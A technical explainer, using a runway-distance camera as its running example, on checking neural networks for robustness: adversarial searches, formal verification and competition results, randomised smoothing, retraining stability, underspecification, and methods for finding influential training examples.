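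Each step needs about as much computation as one training step on one picture, so a search usually takes seconds. If the search finds a permitted change that moves the estimate by 35 metres, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered picture.

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the claim. Mu and Lim note that even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, and a search visits a tiny fraction of them. The search program follows the slope from its starting point, so it may stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one. On a decision tree or lookup table, it has no slope to follow between thresholds.

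There is direct evidence that searches can miss harmful perturbations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems whose designers hid harmful perturbations where projected gradient descent has difficulty finding them. *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) recounts similar evidence from the history of defences. Developers trained networks against single-step searches, and other researchers then broke those networks with many-step searches. Researchers also broke the defence that followed.

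This also makes it risky to rank networks by how often a search fails. A network trained against one search method may resist that method without being more stable in general. Engineers can make a failed search more informative by using several different methods, but this still doesn't prove that the network is stable.

### Proving that no perturbation does harm

Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation in the stated set. The simplest technique, interval propagation, replaces each input value with a range. For example, a pixel with brightness 120 becomes the range from 118 to 122. The program then calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron (a unit of the network) could have. If a neuron computes 3*a* − 2*b*, with *a* between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, its value lies between 3×1 − 2×1 = 1 and 3×2 − 2×0 = 6. The program passes these ranges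 from layer to layer until it reaches the output. If the final range for the distance is 1,488 to 1,515 metres and the original estimate was 1,500, no permitted change can move the estimate by more than 15 metres.

Interval propagation takes little more computation than a few ordinary runs of the network, but the ranges it produces are often much too wide. Suppose that two neurons both compute relu(*x*), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. For *x* between −1 and 1, however, interval propagation gives each neuron the range from 0 to 1 and the difference the range from −1 to 1, because it treats the neurons as independent even though both depend on the same *x*. This extra width accumulates over many layers, and the final range may be useless even for a very stable network.

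Linear bounds keep some of that information. When *x* is between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) lies between the lines *x*/2 and (*x* + 1)/2. The difference between the two neurons is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = ½ and, by the same argument, at least −½, which halves the width of the range. CROWN, a widely used method, passes lines like these through the network, and later versions also adjust their slopes to make the result as tight as possible.

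The remaining error disappears if the program treats negative and positive *x* separately, because relu(*x*) is exactly 0 when *x* is below 0 and exactly *x* when *x* is above 0, and *x* − *x* = 0. Branch and bound uses this idea. The program splits a case whose bounds are too loose, calculates new bounds for each part, and discards a part as soon as its bounds satisfy the claim. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 relu neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method is practical only because it discards most cases early.

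To use an exact solver, engineers write each layer of the network as equations, with an on/off variable for every ReLU. They then add the opposite of the claim, which is that some permitted change moves the estimate by more than 20 metres. If the solver finds values that satisfy everything, it has found a harmful perturbation, and if it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the claim.

A verification method is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Interval propagation and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, because their bounds can be too loose to decide whether a claim holds. Exact solvers are sound and complete, and so is branch and bound when it can split every ReLU, but these methods may take too long to be practical.

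### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked the networks against ten requirements with an exact solver called Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues report that some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

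These requirements cover whole regions of possible aircraft states, so they are broader than the camera claim, which concerns the surroundings of one picture. They are manageable because the networks have only five inputs. In the 2026 competition, programs had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and requirement. Three programs settled all of them, proving that the network meets the requirement in 139 cases and breaks it in 47, about a quarter. Nine years of progress have therefore turned an open-ended computation into one that takes minutes.

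The rest of the competition gives an idea of what larger networks allow. The table lists the best result in five of the test sets:

| Task of the networks | Parameters (mostly weights) | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Generating pictures of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
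| Classifying digits and small pictures | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 84% |
| Classifying small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The picture generators are the largest networks here but not the hardest to verify, probably because only five numbers can vary at their input. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only one pixel. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because larger ones are so difficult to verify.

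The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that combines a gradient search with linear bounds, settled 46%. These figures don't predict how well either program would do on a new network, because participants voted on which test sets to include and the designers of several sets had removed problems that simple methods could solve. The test sets also change from year to year, so a higher or lower share would not by itself measure progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 test sets in the main part, which grew to 24 in 2026.

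When a program can't decide some cases, the share of stable inputs is known only to within a range. One test set contains six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. The program α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test pictures for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, it proved that 60.3% of the pictures kept the correct label under every change of up to two brightness levels, and it ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. Across all six classifiers, the program failed to settle 2,994 pictures, and these alone took about 35 days of running time.

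The perturbations in such proofs can also be far smaller than those in service. In a test set about indoor robots, the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A camera in the nose of an aircraft vibrates much more than that. *Science of Safe AI* similarly objects that researchers mostly study small numerical changes to pixels, while the disturbances outdoors are rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Engineers have no formula for fog like the one they can write for a change of two brightness levels per pixel.

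### An Airbus network for aircraft maintenance

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) applies search, linear bounds and an exact solver together to a realistic component. Airlines tend to maintain all the aircraft in a fleet as if they had sustained the same stresses. Simulating each aircraft's actual stresses would allow individual maintenance plans, but takes too much computing. Airbus therefore developed a surrogate, a neural network that approximates the simulation. It converts 216 loads on the aircraft into 81 stresses in its structure, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons each. The versions in the study were research prototypes.

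Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random changes around each data point. With 216 inputs, this took a lot of computation and still left most possible changes untested.

The new check allowed each load to vary independently by up to 5% of its own value. All 81 predicted stresses then had to stay close to their original values. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the original prediction for stress *i*, on the network's own scale, and *f*ᵢ(*x*′) is the prediction for the altered loads, the requirement was

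|*f*ᵢ(*x*′) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ 1 if |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ 10, and
|*f*ᵢ(*x*′) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ 0.05 × |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| otherwise.

The engineers called this the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted region on a graph. A data point failed if any of the 81 stresses could break its limit.

They examined 1,000 test points that represented the operating conditions. A gradient search of 20 steps tried to push each stress above and below its limits. Points that survived went to CROWN, and any that CROWN could not prove went to an exact solver, with up to 300 seconds for each. The study gives full results for two of its five networks, one after 2 epochs of training and one after 500, an epoch being one pass through the training data:

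| Result for 1,000 points | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Refuted by exact solver | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for the whole sequence | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

In total, the engineers proved 55.8% of the points stable for one network and 55.2% for the other. The exact solver found no failures that the search had missed, so every point the search failed to break was stable, but the engineers needed the proofs to know this. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger searches. Longer training did not make the networks more stable, and it left more points for the slow exact solver.

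Part of the failure rate of about 44% may come from the requirement. Suppose a stress is the difference between the effects of two loads, 200 and 100. Raising the first by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 210 − 95 = 115, which is 15% above the original 100. A perfect simulation would also break the limit. The study compares the network with the limits, not with the simulation's own response to the same changes, so it can't separate the network's sensitivity from that of the problem. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits. They also found that almost all the failures involved stresses above 10. One reason could be that the permitted change drops from 1 to 0.5 at that value.

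The proofs cover 1,000 test points and their immediate surroundings. Even if engineers settle every test point by proof, they still have to treat the 1,000 as a statistical sample to draw conclusions about other points in future flights. If those flights are similar, the share of stable points is probably within about 3 percentage points of the share measured in the test.

In a later presentation, *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) reported that about 40% of the outputs caused the problems and most of the others were stable. To improve stability, the team then trained separate networks for five of the problematic outputs, with formal bounds in the training objective. This lowered the success rate of the search by a modest 5–10%, and these networks had one output each instead of 81.

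### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for classifiers that are too large for formal verification, and it doesn't require analysing the network's layers. Engineers make many copies of a picture, add independent random noise to every value in each copy, and classify each copy with the network. The most frequent label becomes the system's answer.

The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *σ*. From the counts, the engineers calculate a cautious lower limit *p*₁ for the probability of the winning label and an upper limit *p*₂ for the runner-up. No change to the original picture with a Euclidean length below

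*r* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can then alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean (or below it, if negative) at which a normal distribution has a share *p* of its values to the left. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, and for *p* = 0.01 it is −2.33. With noise of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a winning probability of 0.99 and a runner-up at 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

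The formula assumes the least favourable arrangement of labels, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from the other. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the input, which is again a distance of 1.16 (2.33 × 0.5). A shift shorter than this leaves more than half of the copies on the winning side, so the majority label stays the same.

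Certifying a larger radius soon takes much more computing. If all of 3,000 copies receive the same label, the engineers can claim a winning probability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.55. With 30 million copies, all given the same label, the radius is 2.60, an increase of only two-thirds for ten thousand times as much computing.

Cullen and colleagues note that the method works with almost any network design, and that many processors can share the work. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed system, so the finished product has to add the noise and take the vote for every picture. The certificate also holds only with the chosen level of confidence. Noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, so developers normally have to train the network on very noisy pictures, in which a distant runway may disappear.

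For the runway camera, the radius would also be too small to cover slight changes across the whole picture. If each picture has a million pixels with three colour values each, changing every value by two brightness levels gives a Euclidean length of about 13.6. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of only about a sixth of a level in every value. It does cover much larger changes to a few pixels, such as those caused by a small speck on the lens. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on which disturbance the engineers expect.

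### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet provide security, and may even weaken it. A certificate can cover a wrong label as well as a right one, so it doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. An attacker who changes a picture enough may get the network to give it a wrong label that has its own certificate. In their extreme example, a classifier ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75 for every picture. Under smoothing with noise of 0.5, every picture would get a certificate with a radius of 0.34.

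An attacker who can see the certificates also learns how much a picture must be altered before its label can change, and can then search for a harmful change more efficiently. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the certificates. They add that a certificate for one kind of change may offer little protection against another, such as a slight rotation, and that many certified distances are still too small to rule out changes that people cannot see. More broadly, they worry that a buyer who hears "certified" or "guaranteed" may leave out other safeguards.

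Part of this criticism is weaker when there is no attacker. Sensor noise does not change in response to certificates, and engineers can measure how large it gets. During development they also know the correct labels, so they can measure certified accuracy, which counts only certificates for correct labels. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label will stay the same if an attacker cannot exceed the certified distance. It is still difficult to show that real disturbances stay within that distance. That depends on cameras and weather, so analysing the network cannot establish it.

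They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think that overestimating the protection could cancel the benefit. They support this claim about how people behave mainly by comparison with privacy technology, not with cases in which certificates led a team to drop other defences. They then consider the reply that researchers are still writing for technical users, who understand the limits, and answer that others will eventually rely on the same words.

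Many verification methods model a network with exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same network, and a proof about the ideal network may fail for the deployed one when its output is close to a limit.

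This problem affected the competition's own rules. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample even if it broke a claim only within a small numerical tolerance, so one program could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and ran each one in a fixed software environment. If the output broke the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers did not use it against programs that had proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these borderline cases still depends on the software and hardware.

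At least one verifier, PyRAT, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also leave a margin for them. If they need a limit of 20 metres and know that rounding moves the estimate by less than 0.1 metres, they can prove a limit of 19.8 metres.

Mistakes in the verification programs themselves are harder to allow for. Eight of the thirteen programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT in fourth place gave 94, and Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include problems whose answers they already know. In the longer term, they want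 each program to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. A safety assessor would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verification program.

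## Would slightly different training data have produced a different system?

A proof or a long test of the runway camera applies to one finished network, but the developers would have got a different network if one data-collection flight had been cancelled or they had used another random seed. Testing the final network doesn't settle the matter, because the tests cover only a limited set of pictures. If other networks trained by the same procedure score equally well but give different answers for a runway in low sun, the developers have no good reason to trust the one they happened to get. The same problem arises whenever they retrain the system after release.

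### Uniform stability and its bound

Learning theorists describe how wrong a prediction is with a number called the loss, such as the absolute error. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define uniform stability as a limit on how much one training example can change it. Let *A*(*S*) be the model that a procedure produces from a training set *S* of *n* examples, and *A*(*S* without *i*) the model it produces when example *i* is missing. The procedure has uniform stability *β* if

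|loss of *A*(*S*) on *z* − loss of *A*(*S* without *i*) on *z*| ≤ *β*

for every training set *S*, every example *i* in it, and every possible case *z*.

Suppose, for example, that all the right answers lie between 0 and 1, and that a procedure ignores its inputs and always predicts the average of the training answers. Removing one of the *n* training answers moves the average by at most 1/*n*, so *β* = 1/*n* when the loss is absolute error.

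A small *β* limits how far the training error can understate future error. The understatement arises because the procedure has already adapted to the examples on which developers measure the training error. To see how large it can be, compare a model that trained on a certain example with a model that trained on a different example in its place. Replacing an example amounts to one removal and one addition, so the two models' losses on the original example differ by at most 2*β*. Averaged over all the training sets the developers might have drawn, future error therefore exceeds training error by at most 2*β*. Their actual training set may be an unlucky one, but no single example can move the gap much, so the gap is rarely far from its average. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

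future error ≤ training error + 2*β* + (4*nβ* + *M*) × √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *M* is the largest possible loss.

With 10,000 examples, *β* = 1/*n*, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05), the gap is at most about 0.06. The term 2*β* is 0.0002, the bracket is 4 + 1 = 5, and the square root is about 0.0122, so the bound is 0.0002 + 5 × 0.0122.

This bound is far too loose for a safety rate. Even with zero training error, an average loss of 0.06 could mean complete failure in six of every hundred cases. More data helps slowly, because the bound shrinks only with the square root of *n*. With *β* still equal to 1/*n*, reducing the gap to 0.001 takes about 37 million examples, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 37 trillion. By comparison, 3,000 independent test pictures without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%. The bound also assumes that future cases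 come from the same source as the training data.

If a classifier's loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, *β* can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for a procedure that always returns the same classifier. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use the score that determines the label, and count a partial loss when the score is on the right side of the point where the label changes but within a distance *γ* of it. If removing an example moves the score by at most *β*, the partial loss changes by at most *β*/*γ*. Wide margins thus protect a classifier against changes in the training data as well as in the input.

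The theorem covers procedures that involve no random choices and ignore the order of the examples, so it does not apply to the usual way of training a neural network. Theorists have since proved related results for gradient descent, the method used to train most networks, under conditions that include a limit on how often it uses each example.

### How techniques differ

A regularised linear model is nearly as stable as a plain average. Its training procedure minimises the average loss plus a penalty, *λ* times the squared length of the weight vector. For a loss based on absolute error, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that *β* is at most *κ*²/(2*λn*), where *κ* is the greatest length an input can have. If *κ* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, this bound is 1/*n*. If *λ* is only 0.01, it rises to 50/*n*, and with 10,000 examples and answers between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap is then above 2, which is too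 large to be useful. But a strong penalty keeps the weights small even where larger ones would fit the data better. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a procedure has to make a significant number of training errors to be stable in their sense.

A nearest-neighbour rule labels a new case by a vote among the *k* most similar of its *n* training examples. Removing an example can affect only the cases for which it was one of those *k*, and a randomly chosen new case has at most a *k*/*n* chance of being one of them. With five neighbours and 10,000 examples, that is 0.05%. But the rule has the worst possible uniform stability, because a single example may decide the vote for some case. If only a handful of training pictures show haze, one mislabelled picture could affect every hazy approach while leaving the average error almost unchanged.

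Decision trees can change much more. Suppose a tree has to sort 100 pictures into "near" and "far", and its training procedure chooses as the first test the one that sorts the most pictures correctly. A test of the runway's apparent width gets 90 right, and a test of the hangars' apparent height gets 89. If somebody then corrects the label on one picture that the width test had got right and the hangar test had got wrong, the scores become 89 and 90, and the tree starts with the hangar test instead. That test splits the pictures into different groups, so every later test can change too.

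Deep networks are sensitive to the training data and to the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an early difference can lead to quite different final weights. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the usual training objective doesn't make different runs converge on the same set.

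In the 1990s, the statistician Leo Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the training set could produce a very different model. He counted decision trees and neural networks as unstable, and nearest-neighbour rules as stable.

### Running a retraining test

For most networks there is no useful value of *β*, so developers have to train again and compare. They choose changes that correspond to something that could really have happened:

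| Change before retraining | What it imitates for the runway camera |
|---|---|
| New seed, same data | Another run of the same program |
| Leave out one flight's 300 pictures | A cancelled flight |
| Draw a new set of flights at random from the old ones, allowing repeats | Another data-gathering campaign in the same conditions |
| Change a small share of the labels | Errors in the satellite positions |
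| Add measured sensor noise to the pictures | A slightly different camera |

Drawing with repeats leaves out about 37% of the original items on average, so it is a larger change than it may seem. The developers should draw whole flights rather than single pictures, because pictures from one flight resemble each other so closely that removing a few takes away hardly any information.

Testing should start by retraining the network on the same data with only the random seed changed. Removing a flight also changes the order in which the remaining pictures reach the network, so some of the resulting difference comes from the new order and not from the missing flight. If new seeds alone move the estimates by 40 metres on average, and new seeds plus a missing flight move them by 41, removing the flight has little effect.

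Two models can have the same average accuracy and still disagree on individual cases, so developers also have to compare their answers case by case. Suppose two classifiers each label 950 out of 1,000 test pictures correctly. If both make the same 50 mistakes, they agree on every picture. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 9.5% of the pictures, and if their mistakes don't overlap at all, they disagree on 10%. For a classifier, developers can report the share of cases on which two retrained models differ, averaged over all pairs of models. For the camera, they would calculate the spread of the distance estimates for each picture, then look at the pictures with the largest spread to see what they have in common.

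The number of retrainings limits what the test can show. If 20 retrained networks are all acceptable, the developers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of networks trained this way would be unacceptable. Each retraining of a large network may take days, so few teams will do enough of them to detect rare faults in the procedure.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the usual source but behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model, in which the number of infected people at first grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/*D*, where *D* is the number of days a person stays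 infectious. A transmission rate of 0.4 a day with *D* = 5 gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and a rate of 0.25 with *D* = 20 gives 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected at once if *D* is 5, and about 48% if it is 20. A program that fits the model to early data will return one version or the other depending on where its search began.

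To look for the same effect in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs 50 times with different seeds. They also took a larger network called BiT, which had already trained on 300 million other pictures, and ran its final training stage on ImageNet 30 times. They then tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on artificially degraded copies, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets, both in percent:

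| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy differed by ten or twenty times as much on some degraded ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was at most weakly related to accuracy on the degraded pictures, so the developers could not have used it to choose a good seed. These networks are old now. BiT, which was larger than ResNet-50 and trained on more data, was much more accurate on every test, but its results still differed between seeds.

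The answers to individual pictures varied more than the averages. On average, two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Each was wrong on 24%, so they could have disagreed on up to 48%. They disagreed on far fewer because they shared many of their mistakes. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. BiT networks disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ordinary ones.

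D'Amour and colleagues found less clear-cut evidence in medicine. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease in diabetics, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. The networks' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.007), although only 287 pictures came from that type of camera. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in how well they did on different skin types, but only one of the four types checked showed more variation than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03). One such result in four checks is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

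Simple models can be underspecified too. In a study of eye pressure, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models from genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group without losing accuracy. Each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. They performed about equally well on British volunteers, but their performance varied widely on volunteers with other backgrounds, and a model's rank in one population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). A penalty on the weights makes a linear model stable for a given set of inputs, but the choice of inputs can still be unstable.

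Disagreement among retrained models can show that the data leave a question open, but models that agree may all have learned the same misleading pattern. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks, which surgeons had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so retraining with a hundred seeds would probably have produced a hundred networks that relied on ink. To find such a pattern, developers need test pictures without it.

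### Certificates across seeds

Two networks with the same accuracy can also differ in how many of their answers a verification program can certify. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They then ran the verification program α,β-CROWN on 100 test pictures per network, for up to five minutes each, and counted how many labels it could prove stable.

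For the digits, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At a perturbation size of 0.007, the program certified 54% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. For the Mars pictures, the standard deviation was 0.2 points in accuracy and between 5 and 12 points in the certified share, depending on the perturbation size.

The contrast with accuracy is partly a product of the design, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set test accuracy. The certified share also depends on the perturbation size. For the digits, the average share fell from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the perturbation a network can withstand, which is about a seventh of 0.007. So the networks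 may have differed much less in the perturbation size they tolerated than in their certified shares. But a specification will usually name a fixed perturbation size, and a modest difference in tolerance can then decide whether a network passes.

The smaller spreads for Mars are harder to interpret. Even if all ten networks were equally likely to certify any given picture, their certified shares would still differ by up to about 5 points by chance. Most of the Mars spreads are close to that, and only the 12-point spread at the largest perturbation clearly exceeds it.

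Le and Cao also examined 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness, including Hu and colleagues' on LipNeXt. None reported a confidence interval, and their largest improvements ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, less than the highest standard deviation in either experiment. Le and Cao infer that such improvements are probably unconvincing. The missing intervals are a weakness, but the comparison is indirect because Le and Cao's twenty networks had ordinary training, whereas most of the papers concern networks designed or trained for certification. The experiment doesn't show whether those networks vary less from seed to seed.

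A developer might train ten networks and ship the one with the most certificates. Those certificates would still be valid, but the network may have a smaller certified share on other pictures. Le and Cao tested this by splitting the 100 pictures into halves and comparing each network's certified share on the two. For the digits the correlation was at least 0.97, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For Mars it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, a rough estimate because there were only ten networks. Choosing the best seed is defensible if the developer then measures the chosen network on fresh pictures and reports that result, along with the number of networks tried.

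Choosing a seed by average accuracy is less promising. Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds' accuracy on one set of test pictures had a correlation of only 0.03 with their accuracy on another. Small differences in accuracy between seeds may therefore be mostly luck in the choice of test pictures, even when the networks disagree about many individual pictures.

### Finding the few examples that decide a result

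Retraining on random subsets of the data is unlikely to leave out exactly the few examples on which a conclusion depends. Trying every combination is infeasible. There are about a billion ways to leave four examples out of 400, and testing them all would take about 33 years at one second per analysis.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a shortcut for checking whether removing some examples would reverse the conclusion of a statistical analysis in economics. They give every example a weight of 1 and calculate, for each one, how fast the result would change if that example's weight fell slightly. They then pick the examples whose removal should push the result most strongly towards reversing the conclusion, and add up their effects to predict the result without them. Finally, they rerun the analysis without those examples. If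 the conclusion reverses, the analysis is certainly sensitive to their removal, even if the prediction was rough.

Applying the method to several well-known studies showed that some results depend on very little of the data. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, removing a single household changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

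A large sample does not prevent this. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence that the true average is positive. But the highest 1% of the measurements average about 2.7, and the average of the rest is about −0.007. With 100 million measurements, the standard error would be ten times smaller, and removing the top 1% would still reverse the sign. Broderick and colleagues stress that this can happen even with a correct model and no gross outliers, whenever the effect is small compared with the variation between individuals. They recommend treating such results as less likely to hold in slightly different populations, rather than discarding them.

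The prediction step can go wrong when examples hide each other's influence. Suppose a program fits a line through the origin to 100 points at *x* = 1, *y* = −0.5 and two points at *x* = 10, *y* = 10. The slope is 0.5. Removing one of the two distant points lowers it to 0.25, since the other still holds the line up. Removing both lowers it to −0.5. Three ways of predicting the effect of removing both give different answers:

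| Method | Predicted slope |
|---|---|
| Add the effects of slightly lowering each weight | 0.17 |
| Add the effects of removing each point alone | 0 |
| Remove one point, recalculate, then remove the next | −0.5 (correct) |

The weight-based prediction gets the sign wrong. The final run would reveal the mistake here, because the method still picks the right two points, but it can pick the wrong ones in other data.

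*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt, Broderick and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on linear regression. Several missed real sensitivity even when the regression had a single input, for example when a small clump of points lay far from the rest. Only the greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential point and recalculates, passed all the tests.

Greedy removal can fail too, because it never puts a point back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential group of three. For the slope of a fitted line through the origin, they use the exact formula

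change in slope = (sum of *x* × *r* over the removed points) / (sum of *x*² over the remaining points),

where *r* is a point's vertical distance from the original line. In the example with two distant points, *x* × *r* is 50 for each of them, so removing both changes the slope by 100/100 = 1. The difficulty is that every removal changes the bottom of the fraction as well as the top.

Konrad and Kuschnig's program starts with a guess *η* for the largest possible change. It gives every point the score *x* × *r* + *η* × *x*², picks the *k* points with the highest scores, and calculates the true change for that group. It uses this value as its next guess and repeats these steps until the group stays the same. They prove that this final group produces the largest change of any group of size *k*. In their timing tests, the program usually took three rounds, and it found the most influential 100,000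 points out of a million in less than a fifth of a second.

They applied it to seven trials of small loans, including the one in Mexico. In two of them, removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy removal usually came close to the largest possible change, but in a trial in Mongolia an early choice made its later results worse.

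The exact method works for one coefficient of a linear model. The runway network has no such formula, and Konrad and Kuschnig note that weight-based approximations are inaccurate for groups of examples and for very influential ones. The network's developers can still retrain it with the pictures from one airport or one flight left out each time. This takes twelve retrainings for the airports and about 167 for the flights, if every flight supplied 300 pictures. It won't find an influential group spread over several flights, but it would show whether the estimates in low sun depend on a single afternoon's data.

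### Averaging many models

Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to reduce instability. A program draws many random samples from the training set, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs by averaging or voting. With neural networks, developers often train all the models on the same training set and change only the random seed.

Averaging reduces only the variation that the models do not share. Suppose that the camera's estimate for a certain picture varies with a standard deviation of 40 metres between seeds, and that the choice of training flights independently adds another 30 metres. A single network then has a total standard deviation of √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. Averaging 16 networks with different seeds divides the 40 metres by √16, leaving 10, but the 30 metres remains because all 16 trained on the same flights. The total is √(10² + 30²), or about 32 metres. Averaging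 a thousand networks would only reduce it to about 30. Bagging also varies the training data, but it can reduce only part of the remaining variation because all its samples come from the same original flights.

A more stable answer is not always more accurate. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that the lower variance from bagging will reduce future error. If 25 retrained classifiers vote on how to label a picture, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. For a harder picture, where each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 15% of the time. Voting makes the result more repeatable in both cases, but for the harder picture that result is usually wrong.

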